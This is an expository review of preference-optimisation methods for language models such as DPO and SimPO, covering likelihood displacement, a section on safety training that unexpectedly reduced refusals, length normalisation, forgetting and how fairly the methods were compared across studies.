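They tested the effect on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-word answer, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows how far the preferred answer's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

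| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Mostly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", forms of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", forms of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |

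In the last row the displacement is harmless, since "yes" in lowercase or with a leading space means the same thing. In the other rows, some of the probability went to answers with a different or opposite meaning. Earlier work had attributed the effect to the model's limited capacity, the number of training examples or the length of the responses. None of these can fully explain the effect if it appears with one prompt and one-token answers. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO and with models trained without the supervised step.

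### Finding the pairs that cause it

For longer responses, the theory leads to a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). If H_c is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response, and H_r is the same for the rejected one, then

CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

This is a simplified form of the condition for displacement. The full theory also has a coefficient for each pair of positions, but Razin and colleagues set every coefficient to 1 because most were positive in the models they examined.

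To test the measure, they ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model with DPO on each group. The chosen responses' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher CHES scores and rose in groups with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the falls. Displacement therefore depends on how the model represents the two responses, not simply on how much wording they share.

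The pairs with high CHES scores often had a longer rejected response, which fits the effect of the length term described earlier.

### Safety training that weakened refusals

Displacement matters most if the probability moves to harmful answers. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two answers from the model they were training and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals as better and used a small reward model to break ties. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

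The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also made similar refusals less likely, much as in the "No" and "Never" experiment. However, training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal also lowered the refusal rate.

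Three changes prevented the drop in refusals: training on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models, adding a supervised term on the chosen response, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after correcting the scores for length. Filtering by CHES score raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. Keeping 15% of the pairs also prevented the drop, but refusals fell again when Razin and colleagues kept more.

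A developer could avoid much of this problem by not building pairs from two refusals. Razin and colleagues don't claim that harmful displacement is universal, and they note that DPO's success in general instruction-following suggests displacement is often harmless there. They didn't test whether their filter helps in that setting.

### Does a reference or averaging prevent it?

The main theory covers any loss that depends on the difference between the two total log-probabilities. This includes SLiC-HF's preference term, which uses the total score, and DPO and IPO, which use the ratio score. Razin and colleagues extend it to SimPO and to losses with a supervised term, but their experiments use DPO and IPO.

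A reference model doesn't prevent displacement, because it changes only w, a positive factor that multiplies the changes in both log-probabilities equally. For a single pair, the reference can slow a fall or end it sooner, but it can't turn a fall into a rise. With many pairs, it also changes how much each pair contributes.

Averaging removes one cause. Let m_c and m_r be the two gradients divided by the lengths of their responses. The chosen response loses probability when

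n_r (m_c · m_r) > n_c (m_c · m_c) with a summed score

m_c · m_r > m_c · m_c with an averaged score

A longer rejected response makes the first condition easier to meet but does not directly affect the second, which has the same form as the length-corrected CHES score that Razin and colleagues used for their filter. Similar responses can still meet the second condition, and for two refusals of equal length, averaging does not change the direction of the update.

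Measurements on trained models confirm that averaging isn't enough. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and SimPO at the same learning rate. In the responses they analyzed, the average token's log-probability fell by 0.30 with DPO and by 0.93 with SimPO. On the weaker OLMo-7B, it fell more with DPO (0.16) than with SimPO (0.06), but SimPO used a lower learning rate and barely changed the model.

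Most of the fall came from a few tokens. In the Mistral model trained with DPO, 4.9% of the tokens lost more than 2 in log-probability, and these accounted for about two-thirds of the net fall. Many were full stops, line breaks or common words such as "the". Liu and colleagues had also found that a few tokens change by very large amounts at low β. Im and colleagues argue that this concentration explains how a model can write better answers even though the chosen responses have become less likely.

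### Holding the pair's probability steady

Im and colleagues propose a penalty on changes in the pair's combined probability:

λ (log [(p(chosen) + p(rejected)) / (p_ref(chosen) + p_ref(rejected))])²

Here p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, p_ref is the same quantity under the reference model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the penalty to length-normalised DPO gives N-DPO, and adding it to SimPO gives N-SimPO. N-SimPO therefore needs a reference model, which SimPO was designed to avoid.

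The worked pair starts with averages of −0.9 and −1.0, so the two values of p add up to 0.77. Suppose training widens the gap between the averages to 0.6. If the averages become −0.7 and −1.3, the sum is still 0.77 and the penalty is almost zero. If they become −1.4 and −2.0, the sum falls to 0.38 and the penalty is about 0.5λ. The preference loss is the same in both cases, so the penalty makes the total loss lower in the first.

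The argument for the penalty is that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so any probability a pair loses goes to responses outside the data. This argument is weaker for long responses. The true probability of the worked pair is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, so keeping it constant would leave the other responses' total practically unchanged. The penalty also uses geometric means, which don't add up to 1, so its effect is closer to keeping the pair's typical token probability near its starting value.

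Low-probability tokens tend to have the largest effect on the penalty's gradient. If the combined probability has fallen, the penalty therefore mostly raises the probabilities of tokens that have become very unlikely.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the change in the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
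|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3%, −3.3 | 26.7%, +1.1 | 5.2%, −0.7 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1%, −3.4 | 25.5%, +3.7 | 8.7%, −4.8 |
| DPO + supervised term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models, although the largest relative gain in win rate is 15%, not the "over 20%" that the paper reports. N-SimPO is less convincing because it made little difference on Mistral, raised benchmark scores but lowered the win rate on Llama, and did the reverse on OLMo.

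N-DPO differs from DPO in averaging as well as in the penalty. When Im and colleagues compared N-DPO with and without the penalty, the penalty raised the win rate by 0.7 to 1.9 points. But the N-DPO win rates in that comparison don't match those in the main results. For Llama, the version without the penalty reached 28.5%, higher than the 25.0% for full N-DPO in the table above. The gain over DPO may therefore come as much from averaging or tuning as from the penalty.

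It is also uncertain how well the penalty prevents displacement. On Llama, the chosen responses' probability stayed about level with N-DPO but fell with DPO. But on Mistral, their average log-probability per token fell by 0.48 with N-DPO and 0.30 with DPO, and on OLMo it fell by 0.38 and 0.16. The final N-DPO runs used learning rates about three times those of the DPO runs, which may explain the larger falls. The penalty may have made those higher rates usable, but without runs at equal rates this is a guess.

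### What limits drift without a reference

Falling probabilities on the training pairs are one sign of a more general problem: the model may drift too far from its starting point and lose abilities it had. DPO's reference model is supposed to limit this drift, but Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training.

SimPO has no such constraint even in theory, but Meng and colleagues found that its KL divergence from the starting model was "reasonably small". They give three reasons: a small learning rate, preference data that covers many kinds of task, and language models' general ability to learn from new data without forgetting old knowledge. They didn't test these reasons separately.

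They measured the divergence on chosen responses from held-out pairs, so it may miss drift in the model's own answers. Raising β reduced the divergence for both methods, more sharply for DPO. SimPO has no reference model, so its β can't pull the model towards one, but a larger β makes each pair's weight fade at a smaller gap in average log-probability. With β = 10 and γ = 3, the worked pair would reach a weight of 0.01 at a gap of 0.76 instead of 2.8.

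On Mistral-Base, a smaller β gave a higher win rate despite a larger divergence from the starting model, possibly because staying close to a weak starting model has little value. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's answers degenerate.

### The learning rate and forgetting

After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users reported that the models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. Meng and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B at several learning rates. They ran GSM8K and MMLU without worked examples in the prompt. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

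| Model and training | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 26.0% | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| + SimPO | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| + SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| + SimPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | – | 51.1% | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| + DPO | – | 67.8% | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| + SimPO | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7% | 88.3 | 72.2 |
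| + SimPO | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4% | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| + SimPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 71.0% | 87.4 | 71.5 |

For Llama, doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 9 points but lowered the GSM8K score by almost 20. A developer who looked only at the win rate would have chosen the most damaged model. Gemma lost almost nothing at the same learning rate. Meng and colleagues suspect some underlying difference between the two models but don't identify it.

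Forgetting on Llama seems to depend more on how far training moves the model than on whether the loss includes a reference. On the same Llama data, the starting model scored 68.7 on GSM8K with five worked examples, compared with 55.7 for SimPO, which has no reference, and 54.5 for DPO, which has one. Of the nine methods compared, the four with length-controlled win rates above 45% all lost 12 to 16 points on GSM8K, and three of those four use a reference. The other five had win rates below 40% and lost at most 10 points.

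Displacement could contribute to the drop in mathematics performance. Meng and colleagues suggest that preference training may not make correct solutions more likely, and they cite earlier work on pairs that differ in a single token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5".

Çağatan and Akgün also found that SimPO depends heavily on the learning rate. They trained the one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. At 10⁻⁶, a rate that works for DPO on this task, SimPO over-optimised at every γ from 0 to 2. The log-probabilities of the training responses fell to extreme values and the model got worse. A larger γ increased the over-optimisation. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO trained well. They conclude that a low learning rate can act as an anchor in place of the reference but doesn't rule out over-optimisation.

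### An entropy bonus in online training

The total score corresponds to an objective that rewards entropy, as shown earlier. Çağatan and Akgün asked whether an entropy bonus could also replace the reference in online training, where the model writes new answers throughout and a reward model scores them. They used a reinforcement learning method called RLOO on the Reddit summaries and maximised

reward model's score − (β / n) log π(y | x)

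The second term is the entropy bonus, divided by length. In comparison runs, the same method with the usual KL penalty was stable for all three model sizes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

| Pythia model | Entropy bonus at 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus at lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | Over-optimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |
| 2.8B | Over-optimised | Over-optimised at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6.9B | Over-optimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

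The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its supervised starting point at any of the six bonus strengths tested. The smallest model improved at the lower rate, but it did about equally well with no bonus, so the bonus wasn't what kept it stable.

Their explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference, which pulls it back, but an entropy bonus grows as the model's answers become less probable, so it can reward further drift. The bonus rose during training in the runs that over-optimised and fell in the stable runs. Reversing its sign, so that the model was rewarded for low entropy, stabilised the smallest model at 10⁻⁶. But no setting gave stable improvement on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, so the sign of the bonus can't be the whole explanation.

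Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so chance could explain the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable. It is unlikely to explain the repeated failures across six bonus strengths. They tested only one task and one family of models. They tried to add Anthropic's dialogue data but failed because they couldn't reproduce the DPO baseline.

These results provide little evidence about how stable SimPO is. In online training, the model can find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and then produce more of them. An offline loss uses a fixed set of pairs and has no explicit entropy term. Its link to the entropy objective holds only at the optimum, and does not hold for SimPO's averaged score.

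Çağatan and Akgün attribute part of SimPO's offline stability to the fixed data. They also argue that γ can stand in for the reference. During DPO training on the Reddit summaries, the reference's log-probability gap stayed within a narrow range, so a constant could roughly replace it. However, they plot batch averages, which hide differences between individual pairs, and the summaries are all short. On UltraFeedback, where one answer can be hundreds of tokens longer than the other, the reference's total gap varies far more from pair to pair. A constant could replace the gap there only if each answer's log-probability were first divided by its length.

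## What controlled comparisons show

A comparison of methods tests their scores fairly only if every method gets the same data and equally careful tuning. The best-known evidence that the averaged score beats the ratio score is a 2024 benchmark in which Meng and colleagues trained four starting models with SimPO and eight other losses. They used the same pairs, a batch size of 128 and a single epoch for every method, and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

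The table shows five of the nine methods. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in per cent.

| Method | Score | Supervised term | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| SLiC-HF | Total | Yes | 10.9 / 7.3 | 24.1 / 18.9 | 12.3 / 6.0 | 26.9 / 26.2 |
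| CPO | Total | Yes | 9.8 / 6.9 | 23.8 / 22.6 | 10.8 / 5.8 | 28.9 / 28.8 |
| RRHF | Averaged | Yes | 11.6 / 5.8 | 25.3 / 18.1 | 12.1 / 6.3 | 31.3 / 26.5 |
| DPO | Ratio | No | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| SimPO | Averaged | No | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

For all four models, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. The two methods scored about the same on other tests. On MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, their grades were identical to one decimal place for every model. On six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, their averages never differed by more than 0.7 points.

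The methods with a supervised term all had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO, whether they used the total or the averaged score. The supervised term probably explains much of this. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO in a later run, its win rate fell to 41.4%. This is close to the results on the same pairs for RRHF (37.9%) and ORPO (38.1%), which also combine an averaged score with a supervised term. The low results for SLiC-HF and CPO are therefore weak evidence against the total score, especially since the weight of CPO's supervised term was fixed at 1 rather than tuned.

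The Llama-3-Base results for these three methods may also be mislabeled. A second table in the same paper lists SLiC-HF at 12.1%, CPO at 12.3% and RRHF at 10.8%. The second version is more plausible because it pairs CPO's very long answers with the highest raw win rate of the three. In either version, DPO leads all three by almost 6 points or more.

### The same comparison with better labels

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, using it to choose the best and worst of the model's own answers. DPO and SimPO now had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, but SimPO had the higher length-controlled rate, 53.7% compared with 48.2% for DPO. SimPO's answers averaged 1,777 characters and DPO's probably 2,000, which would make SimPO's 11% shorter.

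*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* concludes that differences between algorithms shrink when the starting model is strong and the data is good. This is true of the raw win rate, where SimPO's lead over DPO fell from 2.6 points to zero after the preference data was relabeled. But its length-controlled lead grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points, and its lead on Arena-Hard barely changed. The new labels raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points, which is more than switching from DPO to SimPO did with either set of labels.

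*AlphaPO* (2025), which introduces a modified form of SimPO's score and is unrelated to AlphaDPO, includes new runs of both methods:

| Setup | Method | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO | 22.0% | 22.2% | 14.8% | 2,034 |
| | SimPO | 29.7% | 31.1% | 21.5% | 2,330 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 39.2% | 36.8% | 34.1% | 1,885 |
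| | SimPO | 42.1% | 36.9% | 32.8% | 1,759 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | DPO | 47.2% | 45.6% | 33.4% | 1,974 |
| | SimPO | 51.7% | 46.5% | 35.4% | 1,806 |

On Llama, these runs show the same pattern as Meng and colleagues' rerun. The raw win rates are within a point of each other, and SimPO leads by 3 to 4.5 points after the length correction. The Arena-Hard results have no clear winner, and DPO's 33.4% is doubtful because it lies outside its own confidence interval of 35.5% to 38.0%. On Mistral, by contrast, SimPO won by a wide margin with longer answers.

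New runs therefore reproduce SimPO's lead over DPO in length-controlled win rate. On Llama-3-Instruct, though, the two methods win about equally often before the length correction, and SimPO leads almost entirely because its answers are shorter. The importance of that lead depends on how much one trusts the correction.

### Eight losses with the same tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using about 651 GPU-days. For chat, they first trained each base model on UltraChat conversations and then applied eight preference losses to UltraFeedback pairs. They tried at least six values of β for each loss and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. They also tested the losses on Reddit summaries and mathematics.

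Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, needed changes to fit this scheme because they normally combine supervised and preference training in one stage and have no β. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO starting from a supervised model reached a length-controlled win rate of 13.4% with its supervised term and 24.1% without it, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Scaling the score by a tuned β added another 3.5 points in the main chat experiment. So ORPO's weak results elsewhere may be due more to its supervised term than to its score.

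Four of the eight losses are pairwise, which means that they depend only on the difference between the two scores. The other four are pointwise and push each response's score towards its own target. A simple pointwise loss is

−log σ(score of chosen) − log σ(−score of rejected)

Suppose the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. The logistic pair loss is 0.13 because the chosen response scores 2 higher. The pointwise loss is 1.36, mostly because the rejected response's score is still positive. Lowering both scores by 2 would leave the pair loss unchanged but cut the pointwise loss to 0.63.

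The table gives the best result for each loss. "Summaries" is the share of 500 Reddit summaries that GPT-4o preferred to those in a validation set. The mathematics columns are average success rates on six benchmarks with checkable answers. All figures are percentages.

| Loss | Score | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
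| None | – | – | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Ratio | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Ratio | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Averaged | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Averaged, as odds | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Ratio | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Ratio | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Ratio | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
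| ASFT | Averaged, as odds | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On summaries, DPO and SimPO differ by two wins out of 500. The task is too easy to separate most of the losses.

On Arena-Hard with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. If the type of loss made no difference, the four pairwise losses would have a 1-in-70 chance of taking the top four places. The same split appeared on AlpacaEval 2, and on both tests with Mistral 7B. In mathematics it appeared at 14 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. Chat results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama were mixed.

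Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. A dataset may contain prompts for which all the answers tend to score high or low, and a model trained with a pointwise loss uses capacity to remove this common level even when it already ranks the answers correctly. This would matter only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and can neither remove the common level nor rank the answers on very hard ones. They illustrated the idea on artificial data with networks of one to eight hidden units. DPO, SimPO and ORPO are the same loss in that experiment, so it provides no evidence for choosing between their scores.

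### What the eight losses can't separate

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the type of loss matters most and the score is secondary. Their main comparison of scores is between the log-ratio to a reference, used in DPO, and the log-odds, used in ORPO. But going from DPO to ORPO removes the reference model, introduces averaging and converts probabilities to odds all at once. The main text uses the same symbol for summed and averaged probabilities, and only an appendix shows that SimPO, ORPO and ASFT divide by length and the other five losses don't.

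Using odds is probably the least important of these changes. When a typical token has a probability of about 0.4, the log-odds are roughly the average log-probability plus 0.5. Without its supervised term, ORPO is then roughly SimPO with no target margin, and the two scored almost the same on Arena-Hard.

The study mainly compares the ratio score with the averaged score, and finds little difference between them after tuning. Among the pairwise losses on Arena-Hard, the two that use the averaged score lead by about 2 points, but the confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way. Among the pointwise losses, the one that uses the averaged score comes last. None of the eight losses uses the total score or the averaged ratio score, so the study can't show whether those two would do equally well.

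It also includes an example of a score that does matter. In an extra experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried a score from a method called f-DPO:

−β π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x)

With the pairwise loss, training on this score reached 26.7% in mathematics for the smaller Qwen model and 28.4% for the larger one, 3.4 and 4.4 points below DPO. By comparison, the average gap between the original pairwise and pointwise losses at 14 billion parameters was only about 1.5 points. The poor result may be due to the score's formula. Every response starts at −β, and its score can rise only to zero but can fall without limit, so training can produce a large margin only by making the rejected response much less likely. The claim that "the score is secondary" seems right for the scores in common use, but not for every possible score.

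The reference model may also be more useful when the starting model is weak. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on different fractions of UltraChat before applying each loss. With 5% to 10% of the conversations, the losses reached at least 95% of their full-data results. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than SimPO. Unlike SimPO, they use a reference model and don't divide by length, so either difference could be responsible. The β values and learning rates came from the experiments with all of UltraChat, and SimPO may have needed different ones for a weaker starting model.

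### Typical settings instead of the best ones

Most developers can't afford dozens of training runs, so a method's results with ordinary settings may matter more to them than its best result. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, used about 86,000 GPU-hours to study this question. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, on preference pairs about safety and helpfulness and tested it on prompts from a different dataset. A reward model graded the answers, which were limited to 256 tokens.

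At their best settings, the three methods they compared were close:

| Measure | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the starting model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Average answer length in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

In direct comparisons, SimPO's answers beat DPO's 51.1% to 47.5%, and length-normalised DPO and ordinary DPO were almost level. SimPO and length-normalised DPO, which both average over tokens, gave clearly shorter answers than DPO. Their divergence from the starting model, which Ahrabian and colleagues summed over each answer, was also lower, partly because shorter answers have fewer tokens to sum. Per token, the divergence was about 0.46 for DPO, 0.40 for length-normalised DPO and 0.47 for SimPO, so by that measure SimPO moved about as far from the starting model as DPO did.

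The methods differed more at their 75th-percentile settings (those that beat three-quarters of a method's runs). DPO did much worse there than at its best settings and won only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO. Low values of β gave DPO its best results but also its most variable ones. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend starting with SimPO, with β between 1 and 1.5 and γ near 1.2, because its results depend less on its settings. They would still consider length-normalised DPO where drifting from the starting model could damage other abilities.

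However, the comparison of typical results depends heavily on which settings were tried. DPO's β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5. For a 120-token answer, that is equivalent to a range of 1.2 to 60 in length-normalised DPO, where the values tried ranged only from 1 to 3.5. Four of the five DPO values therefore imply a stronger penalty than any value tried for length-normalised DPO, and the paper itself notes that many DPO runs failed to learn anything beyond the starting model. DPO might look much less fragile over an equivalent range, so the results are better evidence that β = 0.5 is a bad choice than that the ratio score is harder to tune.

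Wu and Echarghaoui cite this work as showing that length-normalised DPO is better than DPO, but the difference for the best runs is too small to support that.

### Unequal searches

The 2024 benchmark has a similar problem. Meng and colleagues searched β values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO, but Gorbatovski and colleagues, using the same training data, got their best DPO results below that range, at 0.005 for Mistral 7B and 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B. Two other groups had also found good results at or below 0.01.

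This may have lowered DPO's score by several points. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led DPO by 7.5 points on Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-Base, but by only 2.5 points on the 8-billion-parameter Llama in the later study. The two models and their supervised training differed, so the wider search may not explain all of the change.

SimPO's published search range is also larger, with 48 combinations of hyperparameters (two values of β, six of γ and four learning rates) against 12 for DPO. Even if all the settings were equally good and scores differed only by chance, the best of 48 runs would tend to beat the best of 12. With a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the expected advantage is about 0.8 points, which is too little to explain SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2.

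Other choices may have worked against SimPO. Meng and colleagues picked the sampling temperature for Llama-3-Base by testing DPO and then used it for all methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only one learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In mathematics, SimPO's best β for both Qwen models was 20, the highest value they tried, so a higher one might have done better.

Some later papers don't retune the older methods. Liao and colleagues seem to have taken their SimPO and DPO results from the 2024 paper, but they also ran a new sensitivity test on Mistral-7B-Base. Of the β values they tried for DPO, only 0.01 gave a fairly good MT-Bench grade, and some of the others left the model worse than before preference training. A comparison that uses a standard β of 0.1 for DPO and tunes only the new method could therefore show a large improvement that has little to do with the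 new score.

### Judges, data and model size

SimPO's advantage over DPO comes from tests judged by a model. On tasks where software could check the answers, DPO scored about 1.3 points higher than SimPO with both Qwen models in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments. At 14 billion parameters, most of that gap comes from one benchmark, MinervaMath, where DPO solved 23.7% of the problems and SimPO solved 18.2%. ORPO, which also averages log-probability over tokens, matched DPO overall, so averaging is unlikely to explain SimPO's lower result. SimPO's target margin or the limited search for β is a more likely cause.

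Preference data can also change which score looks best, as the mixed results for length-normalised DPO showed. SimPO's lead over DPO depends less on the kind of data. In the 2024 benchmark, SimPO led by 6.4 and 3.8 points on UltraFeedback's original pairs and by 5.3 and 4.4 points on the models' own answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues used only existing pairs, and warn that their conclusions may not apply to training in which the model keeps generating new answers.

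Differences between datasets can be as large as those between losses. In the comparison by Djuhera and colleagues, changing only the preference data moved a Llama model's average score by up to 3.8 points. In four of their five datasets, including UltraFeedback, a separate reward model agreed with the labels on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes, but a loss that is less affected by wrong labels could win a comparison on such data even if its log-probability score is no better.

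Results from small models are hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) grades models out of 10 on eight kinds of question, apparently those of MT-Bench. On SmolLM-3B, DPO scored 4.70 and SimPO 4.59, both below the starting model's 4.84. On Llama-3.2-3B, SimPO was ahead, with 6.62 to DPO's 6.45. Gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 on this test could easily be chance. ORPO matched DPO on SmolLM but scored only 2.12 on Llama, and a failure that severe suggests unsuitable settings more than a flaw in how ORPO scores responses.

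Experiments that change only the score avoid some of these problems, but most such experiments in earlier sections covered only one or two models.
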